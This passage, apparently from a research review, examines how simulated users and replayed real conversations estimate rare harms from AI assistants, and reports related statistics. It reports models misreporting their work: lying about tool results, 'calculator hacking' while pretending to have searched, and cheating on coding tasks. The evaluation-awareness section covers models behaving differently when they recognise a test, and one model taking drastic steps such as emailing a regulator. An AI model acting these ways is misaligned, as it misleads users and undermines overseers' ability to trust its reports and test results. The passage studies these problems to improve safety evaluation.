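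Simulated patients can also be believable individually but too uniform as a group. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for people with the same totals. Real patients usually have some symptoms and not others, but the models reported nearly all of them at a middling level.

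People who are pretending make this mistake less than the models do. Students told to fake an injury for a reduction in tuition fees answered "not at all" 90% as often as students who had really been injured, while the models did so at most 37% as often. This is somewhat reassuring about trials in which volunteers play patients, although filling in a questionnaire is much simpler than having a conversation.

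The uniformity also distorted the results of an AI agent that interviewed simulated patients to assess how severe their condition was. The agent's assessment matched the intended severity for about a quarter of patients when their prompt named only a severity, and for about half when it gave a real person's pattern of symptoms. Part of the apparent error probably came from the patients, because models told that they were mildly depressed typically gave answers that scored as moderate depression. The patients also had almost every symptom, so the interviews provided little evidence of whether the agent could recognise that a symptom was absent. Using real symptom patterns restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

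## Whether the gap matters more when harm is rare

Failure was common in the health trial, but a rare harm may occur almost entirely within one small group of users. If a simulator misrepresents that group, its estimate of the harm rate can be almost entirely wrong even though its average results look right.

### One user in a thousand

The prevalence formula works for types of user as well as for kinds of conversation. If each user has one conversation, the harm rate is the sum of w × f over all types, where w is now a type's share of users and f is the probability that a conversation with a user of that type ends in harm.

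Suppose that 99.9% of users are ordinary and come to harm in one conversation in a million, while 0.1% are in crisis and come to harm in 2% of conversations. The overall rate is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.02, or about 2.1 in 100,000, and the users in crisis account for 95% of it.

Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it includes only a tenth of the true share of users in crisis. Suppose also that the assistant does what the user wants in 80% of ordinary conversations and 50% of conversations with users in crisis.

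| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Share in crisis | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful conversations per 100,000 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Successful conversations | 79.97% | 79.997% |

The simulation understates the harm rate sevenfold, but the same error changes the success rate by less than 0.03 percentage points, too little for any tester to notice.

The reason is general. Let d be the largest difference between the real and simulated shares of any group of users, here 0.0009. If the assistant treats each type of user the same way in the simulation as in reality, then for any outcome

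|real rate − simulated rate| ≤ d.

An error of at most 0.09 percentage points is negligible beside a success rate of 80%, but the same limit would allow the harm rate to be wrong by 90 in 100,000, or 43 times the true rate. To guarantee an error smaller than half the harm rate, a tester would have to show that no group's share was off by more than about one in 100,000.

The mix of simulated users matters because the risk is concentrated among certain users, not simply because harm is rare. If every user faced the same risk of 2.1 in 100,000, a simulator with the wrong mix would still give the right answer. Some rare failures are less concentrated than others, because chance in the model's choice of words can produce them even when the user's message stays the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests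 to five small language models. When they took only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

### Two estimates that multiply

To estimate the overall harm rate accurately, a tester needs to know both the share of users in crisis and the harm rate among them, but neither is well known.

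OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. OpenAI gave no figure for the share of conversations, which are what a simulator produces. A tester who used the weekly figure for psychosis or mania would simulate seven times as many such users as one who used the message figure.

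OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers greatly, partly because any useful detector also raises false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves mania, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of all other conversations. It will flag about 11 conversations in 10,000, and only about one in twelve of those flagged will involve mania. A tester who treated the flagged share as the true rate would make mania about eleven times too common.

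The harm rate within the group depends heavily on how the test produces the user's side of the conversation. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded inappropriately to 1.4% of single synthetic messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. The rate was 14% in longer test conversations on the same subject, and 9% when the model took over real conversations that older Claude models had begun. The tests also differed in difficulty and in what counted as appropriate, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a tester who wanted one value of f for users at risk could defend any value from 1.4% to 14%.

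Even small changes in wording can affect how often a model answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request asking the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, one of the five models, would answer harmfully about once in a million attempts. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. This is an extreme case from a small model, and the requests were openly harmful, unlike most messages from people in distress. Still, simulated users are known to write more politely and tidily than people do. The result suggests that these habits could change a harm rate far more than a success rate.

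Errors in the two estimates multiply. If the simulator gives the crisis group a tenth of its true share and produces a third of the true harm rate within it, the group's contribution falls to a thirtieth. In the example, the reported rate would be about 0.17 in 100,000, nearly 13 times too low. The errors can also cancel. A simulator with ten times too many users in crisis, each a tenth as likely to come to harm, would give the right total but badly misrepresent how the assistant treats them.

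A simulator with the wrong share of users in crisis can still rank two assistants correctly. If assistant B harms 1% of users in crisis instead of 2% and is otherwise identical to A, a simulator with too few crisis users still shows that B is safer, at 0.2 in 100,000 against 0.3. But suppose B also harms five ordinary users in a million instead of one. With real users, B is still safer, at 1.5 in 100,000 against 2.1. In the simulation, B looks twice as dangerous as A, because the simulation includes too few of the users whom B harms less often.

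### What a clean test can rule out

Testers often run a few thousand simulated conversations and find no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no harm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations without harm, the limit is about one in 1,000.

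The limit applies only to the kind of conversation the tester sampled. Suppose the simulator never produces a user in crisis. A million of its conversations would have a 37% chance of containing no harm, and the rule would then put the harm rate below 0.3 in 100,000. The true rate is seven times higher. Running more conversations would push the limit even further below the true rate.

The conversations must also be independent. In the health trial, all ten simulated patients given the same scenario and assistant usually made the same choice. Ten runs of one persona may therefore provide little more information than a single run.

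Jones and colleagues get more out of a clean test by asking how close each query came to causing a failure. They call the chance that a given query draws the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if the tester tries it once. They measure this probability for every query in a small test and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the value that only one query in n exceeds, they find that

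−log(−log Q(n))

rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it. For example, suppose one query in 10 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third over a hundredfold increase in queries. The method predicts that it will shrink by another third over the next hundredfold, so one query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 0.2%.

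In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. That is impressive for an extrapolation to 100 times as many queries, and much more informative than reporting that no harm occurred.

Jones and colleagues used a Claude model to write all the queries, including those that stood in for real use. They assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when this assumption fails. Their results support extrapolating from a few simulated users to many simulated users. Extrapolating from simulated users to people is a separate step, and a more precise forecast doesn't make it safer.

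### Oversampling and reweighting

A test with a realistic mix of users contains very few people in crisis. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that 73 queries (0.39%) in the health AI tests it examined mentioned suicidal thoughts. That is a larger share than OpenAI's estimate for messages, but only nine of the 73 were in conversational tests, and most of the rest were online forum posts. If an assistant harmed 2% of such users, nine conversations would have a 17% chance of showing any harm.

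The usual remedy is to oversample the rare group and then reweight the results. As in the correction for look-ahead bias, each conversation's weight is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The tester averages weight × harm over all the test conversations, where harm is 1 or 0. Suppose a tester simulates 5,000 ordinary users and 5,000 in crisis. Each conversation with a user in crisis has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of these conversations will end in harm, so they contribute 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000, which is the correct figure. With 100 failures, its random error will probably be below 20%. A test with the realistic mix would need millions of conversations to be as precise.

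The other half of the test is much less informative. The tester will almost certainly see no harm among the 5,000 ordinary users, but by the rule of three their harm rate could still be as high as 60 in 100,000, nearly thirty times the true overall rate. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would have to simulate three million ordinary users. Oversampling measures harm precisely only in groups the tester already suspects are at risk, and leaves harm to everyone else almost unmeasured.

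Weights can correct a group's share if it is too large or too small, but only if the group appears in the test at all. The method, called importance sampling, therefore requires the test to have some chance of producing every conversation that could end in harm in real use. Simulators have been weak at this since the 1990s because they tend to leave out unusual users.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the assistant's side, where it works well. They alter the assistant's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the unaltered assistant was to write it. They also mix some of the unaltered assistant's behaviour into the altered version so that it can produce any reply the unaltered one can. This method let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

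These weights are exact because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. Nobody can calculate the probability that a real man in a manic episode would write a particular message, so a tester who oversamples users has to estimate the numerator. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer conversations by having a simulator supply the user's messages. Their formula would then weight only the assistant's replies, so any error in the simulator would carry over into the result. They call a realistic model of ordinary users an extremely valuable next step.

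Newer methods don't need an altered assistant. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each fairly common once the previous one has happened, and multiplies their probabilities. The paper applies this to the internal activity of very small language models, but the method is easy to apply to conversations. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is manic, that one manic user in 10 throws away his tablets and tells the assistant, and that the assistant congratulates one in five of the users who do so. Harm then occurs in one conversation in 50,000, but a few hundred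 well-chosen conversations would be enough to estimate the last step. The first two probabilities are facts about people, however, and a simulator can get both wrong.

### What human data can repair

If 2.1 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, a tester needs about 143,000 conversations with real users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is harmful. The largest comparison of simulated customers with people, by Zhou and colleagues, had 495 human conversations. A study of that size would have a 1% chance of including a harmful conversation.

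A large developer could plausibly afford 143,000 conversations, which would cost about $760,000 at the $5.33 that *SimulatorArena* reported for a tutoring session. The tester could expect three harmful conversations, too few to estimate the rate within a factor of two. Nearly all such conversations would involve the 143 or so participants who happened to be in crisis. If the tester could recruit only people in crisis, about 150 conversations would give the same 95% chance of seeing a harm, but the main obstacle is that this experiment would be unethical.

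Small studies can check the behaviour that leads to harm. If half of people do something, a researcher with 495 conversations can estimate its frequency to within about four percentage points. Researchers could measure how often people mention their medication without being asked, or how often they object to bad advice, and then correct the simulator on these points. Common behaviour is worth correcting first because its known errors are large. Seshadri and colleagues measured a calibration error of 15 percentage points for shoppers in the United States, which is about 7,000 times the harm rate in the example. The weakness of this approach is that volunteers with an ordinary complaint may disclose it quite differently from a man who enjoys his mania and doesn't want anyone to end it.

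A more formal way to combine a few human results with many simulated ones is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The method makes no assumptions about how good the predictions are. It averages the predictions over a large sample, then corrects the average with a small sample in which researchers know the real outcomes too. *PERRY* (2025), which deals with evaluating learned policies, gives the estimate as

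estimate = average of f(X) over the large sample + average of (Y − f(X)) over the small sample.

For simulated users, X could be a description of a person and their task, f(X) the result when a simulator plays that person, and Y the result with the real person. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 78% of 10,000 simulated conversations. The real people behind 400 of the descriptions also take part, and the assistant succeeds with 64% of them and 77% of their simulated counterparts. The correction is 64 − 77 = −13 points, so the estimate for real people is 78 − 13 = 65%.

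The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the predictions by a factor, λ, which can be chosen so that the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human data alone. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of human data saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. A simulator that explained half the variation would roughly halve the number of people needed.

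When harm is rare, simulated users barely reduce the number of human conversations needed. Even the best possible simulator, which identifies every user in crisis and gives the true risk for both groups, can't predict which 2% of the users in crisis will come to harm, since that depends on chance. In the example, its predictions would explain only about 2% of the variation in harm, so it would reduce the number of human conversations by about 2%. An automated grader that read the real conversations could explain much more, but real people would have to take part in them first.

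A small human sample can also make the estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose 1,000 people take part, each with a simulated counterpart, and the simulator has too few users in crisis. There is a 98% chance that no one in either group comes to harm. If no one does, every individual correction is zero, and so is the overall correction. The estimate stays at the simulator's 0.3 in 100,000, and the usual formula gives the correction no uncertainty. The confidence interval can then easily exclude the true rate.

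Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, try to make better use of a limited budget by choosing which cases to check. Their method favours cases where the prediction is most uncertain, updates the predictions as results come in, and uses weights to correct for bias in the selection. Every remaining case must keep some chance of selection. This could help a developer that has many real conversations but can afford expert review of only a few. But when the budget was small, the original formula sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow, so Wu and colleagues added a correction.

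All these methods also need human data from the population of interest. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this problem for people who rate an assistant's replies. If the raters differ from that population, or if some drop out because the material is upsetting, the intervals from prediction-powered inference can miss the true value far more often than they should. Guerdan and colleagues combine a model that predicts human ratings with the help of simulated ones and weights that adjust for differences between the groups. Their estimate is valid if either the model or the weights are good enough. But the weights become erratic when the sample includes few of the people who matter, such as people in crisis, and reweighting can't help if it includes none.

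Researchers may still be able to use errors measured in some groups to correct estimates for others. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so agreement among them was weak evidence that they were right. Much of this shared error was the same in every country. Zerhoudi measured it in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

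By analogy, a developer could measure how much more forthcoming simulated users are than real people in ordinary conversations, then adjust the simulated users in crisis by the same amount. This would correct the faults that all simulated users share, but not those that appear only when the simulator plays someone in crisis, which may well matter most. Survey answers are also much simpler than conversations, and an average error of 13 points is still far larger than the rate of a rare harm.

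### Does a failure search need realistic users?

There is a good argument that the gap between simulated and real users doesn't matter when the goal is to find failures. An assistant responds to the text it receives, so if it congratulates a simulated man for throwing away his lithium, it would be just as likely to congratulate a real man who sent the same messages in the same product.

This is true but incomplete, and it explains why crude simulators have been so useful in safety work. The tester should still rerun the conversation from the same point a few hundred times, because the assistant may give that reply nearly always or once in 10,000 attempts. It is a real failure in either case, but how often it happens affects how urgently it needs fixing.

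Jones and colleagues point out that a search optimised to elicit a behaviour can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice. For example, an automated auditor that writes the beginning of the assistant's own reply can produce failures that someone using an ordinary chat window could not. Fixing those failures leaves developers less time to fix the ones that will happen. Unlikely messages still deserve attention when an assistant has many users. Angell and colleagues calculate that a failure with a probability of one in a million will occur about once a day on average if the assistant answers a million queries a day. A tester could reasonably ignore a conversation that might happen once in a decade if the harm is mild, but even that might be too often if the assistant helps with a biological weapon.

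The more serious difficulty arises when the search finds nothing. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can also miss real failures, by searching among the wrong kinds of input or by stopping too early. Parulekar and Liu describe the same problem in methods that estimate the probability of a rare output by searching for inputs that lead to it. If these methods find none, they estimate the probability as exactly zero, even though it isn't. Some other methods tend to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on how bad each mistake would be, and that an overestimate may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks.

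When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on which users the simulator can play. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant fails people who hide their illness. If the search would find such a failure 90% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to 9%. If the simulated users nearly always mention their illness, and the search would therefore find the failure only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. Running the same simulator for longer barely helps if it hardly ever plays a user who hides an illness.

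A search for failures can ignore how common each kind of user is, but finding none is weak evidence of safety unless the simulator can play every kind of user who might be harmed. Tests built from past failures, such as OpenAI's October 2025 mental health tests, are especially likely to miss some of these users. They efficiently check whether a known weakness is gone, but they give little warning of failures that no earlier model had shown. Recordings of real conversations can supply some of the kinds of users that nobody thought to write a persona for.

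## Replaying real conversations instead of simulating users

Recorded conversations also show roughly how common each kind of user is. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses such conversations to estimate before release how a new model will behave. The new model receives the opening of a real past conversation and writes only the next reply, so the method doesn't simulate users, despite its name.

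### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated auditor over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
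4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Replaying real conversations lets a tester take w, each kind of conversation's share in the prevalence formula, directly from the recordings, whereas a tester who simulates users has to estimate it. Replay also lets the tester measure the failure rate f on messages that people really wrote. For example, if a man in a manic episode mentioned his tablets in a joke forty messages into a conversation, the new model receives that joke and the messages before it.

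Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Another language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among types of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Three of that test's six misses were for extremism, where it found no violations in either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test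 in 16.

Replay also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. Six of the 20 categories show how mixed the results were:

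| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

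The forecast for lying about tools was excellent. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. For all three mental health categories, the forecast was slightly worse than assuming no change. Chance may explain part of this, since a rate of 3 in 100,000 means only about six cases in 200,000 conversations.

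Williams and colleagues had registered a test of whether replay would beat the no-change assumption overall, and it did not. For a forecast rate p and K cases among N real replies, the test used the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where lower is better. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error in 8 of 11 categories. Rare harms hardly affect this test. The difference between the two methods on fabricated facts counted about 450 times as much as the difference on delusions and mania.

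The researchers made some of the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the procedure after the release and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before they looked at the real results. The first set did not significantly beat the selected prompts (p = 0.13). The second set did, and still did after the researchers corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures (p = 0.047), but they made those corrections after seeing the results.

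To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own conversations as well as from GPT-5.2's. If r(A → B) is the rate when model A answers openings from conversations with model B, and r(A) is A's real rate, then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix a test set-up more easily than they can predict how people will behave. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, so people had little reason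 to use them differently.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. They showed the model whole conversations and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the reasoning it wrote before replying for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

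| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests were mathematics problems, coding tasks, difficult questions, and scenarios designed to elicit scheming or cheating, rather than conversations with simulated users. The detector often recognised them by obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. These figures therefore don't show how easily a model would recognise a simulated user.

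In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the realism of conversations from Petri, in which a language model plays the user. They showed the tested model a Petri conversation and a real one, and asked it to rank them by realism. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick Petri's as more realistic half the time. They then tried to make Petri more realistic by having a copy of the tested model criticise each message before Petri sent it. Petri revised the message, and the copy chose the most lifelike version.

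| Model tested | Petri picked as more realistic | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Some of this comes from the scenarios, which are more dramatic than most real conversations. To control for this, the researchers started Petri from the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each result with the original session. Even with the better of two methods for improving realism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked Petri's version less than 20% of the time. So most of the giveaway must come from what Petri writes after the first message, which includes both the user's replies and the tool results.

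The true figures may be even lower. Menon found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, picked a Petri conversation 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second in the pair. When the judge rated conversations one at a time, no Petri conversation scored higher than any real one.

A model can also mistake a real person for a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the realism of real conversations. The model judged harmful requests the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions the most, with users in unusual or vulnerable situations in between. So even a perfect simulation of a man in a manic episode might look like a test. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 replied to real harmful requests, they mentioned being tested only about 1% of the time.

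It is less clear how much evaluation awareness changes the results. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and filtered out implausible messages, which reduced how often Claude models showed awareness by a median of 47%, but most models misbehaved about as often as before. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri real codebases and instructions. This raised the share of Petri's coding conversations picked as real from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its tasks about as often as before. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, the more realistic conversations increased worrying behaviour in three models and reduced it in GPT-5.5.

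Those last changes may have little to do with awareness, because the revisions also changed what the simulated user did. The original Petri tended to make harmful requests openly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them, but it went along more often when the revised version built up to the request gradually. Both Claude models also gave in after a sympathetic user objected once. GPT-5.5 improved mainly because the realistic conversations lacked the blunt provocations that had led it to drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. A crude simulator can therefore miss some failures and produce others that would rarely happen in real use.

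Replayed conversations may be easier to recognize as tests than the 5.1% suggests. In that comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the choice of model that wrote the assistant's side affects how much a conversation looks like a test, and that regenerating up to the last nine messages didn't remove the effect. The effect was largest between model families, so it may be small when one GPT-5 model continues another's conversations.

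### What replay leaves out

The user's messages in a replay were written to a different assistant. Suppose the old model urged a man who takes lithium to call his doctor, and he did. The recording ends there, so the replay doesn't test how the new model would answer the messages he would have sent if the old model had praised his energy instead.

Replay can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation, because it generates only one reply. Suppose a new assistant has a 0.1% chance at each reply of starting to encourage a manic user, and keeps going once it starts. In conversations of 20 replies, about 1% of its replies would be harmful. If the old model never did this, replay would show a rate of only 0.1%, because the encouragement hasn't begun in any of the replayed conversations. Many-turn tests with simulated users can catch this pattern if the simulated users respond as people would.

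Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no details. Their graders judged only the final reply for each kind of misbehaviour, which may have made any improvement hard to detect. OpenAI calls simulating more turns a possible area for future work, but this would require a simulated user, which would introduce the simulator gap.

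Replaying conversations also can't reliably measure very rare harms. OpenAI says that the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. Even a harm that occurs in one reply in 50,000, which is above that limit, would appear only about four times in 200,000 replays. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A million replays would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, but this can't help with a danger that comes from an ability the old model lacked, because no recorded conversation would require that ability.

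The recordings don't cover all users either, because the researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who talk about suicidal thoughts or delusions may be more likely than others to choose a temporary chat or withhold permission. If so, both the forecast and the check after release would underestimate the frequency of harm to them, even if the two agreed perfectly.

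For some kinds of misbehaviour, graders also need to read the model's reasoning, for example to tell a lie from a mistake. This may become harder, as OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

When the assistant uses tools, replay needs a simulator. An untested coding agent can't safely repeat its work on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results of its commands. When the simulator had no extra help, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the sessions apart. This is a good result, though the judge was a single language model. OpenAI has since used the method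 for its coding agents. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks before releasing that model.

### A public version, and who gets to use it

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting their conversations be published. Averaged over three models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

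Replaying conversations that are two or three years old predicts real-world misbehaviour surprisingly well. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that replaying WildChat even revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at about the rate seen in real use. But individual forecasts can be far off. Across the five models they studied, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks.

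WildChat is particularly weak for studying harms that develop slowly. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one or two messages, and 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also note that people who agree to publish their chats may avoid the sensitive subjects that are most needed in a mental health test.

Replaying real conversations and simulating users can produce very similar rankings of models. Sheahan and Carroll had models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat openings, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is some of the best evidence that a test with unrealistic users can still put models in the right order. However, the rankings may be similar because both methods mostly detect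 common faults, such as overconfidence or poor judgement about when to refuse. If so, the correlation is weak evidence about rare, serious faults. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models.

Replay exposes no one to the new model's replies, but it uses messages that real people wrote, sometimes in a crisis. OpenAI says it automatically removed account details and identifying information, and published only totals. A detailed description of someone's illness may still identify them without a name, which is a good reason not to publish such conversations.

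As a result, the company that built the model holds the best evidence about its safety, and outsiders can't check that evidence. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers test public collections of conversations against their private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat, so that outsiders know which forecasts to trust. Those collections would also have to be much larger to forecast rare harms.
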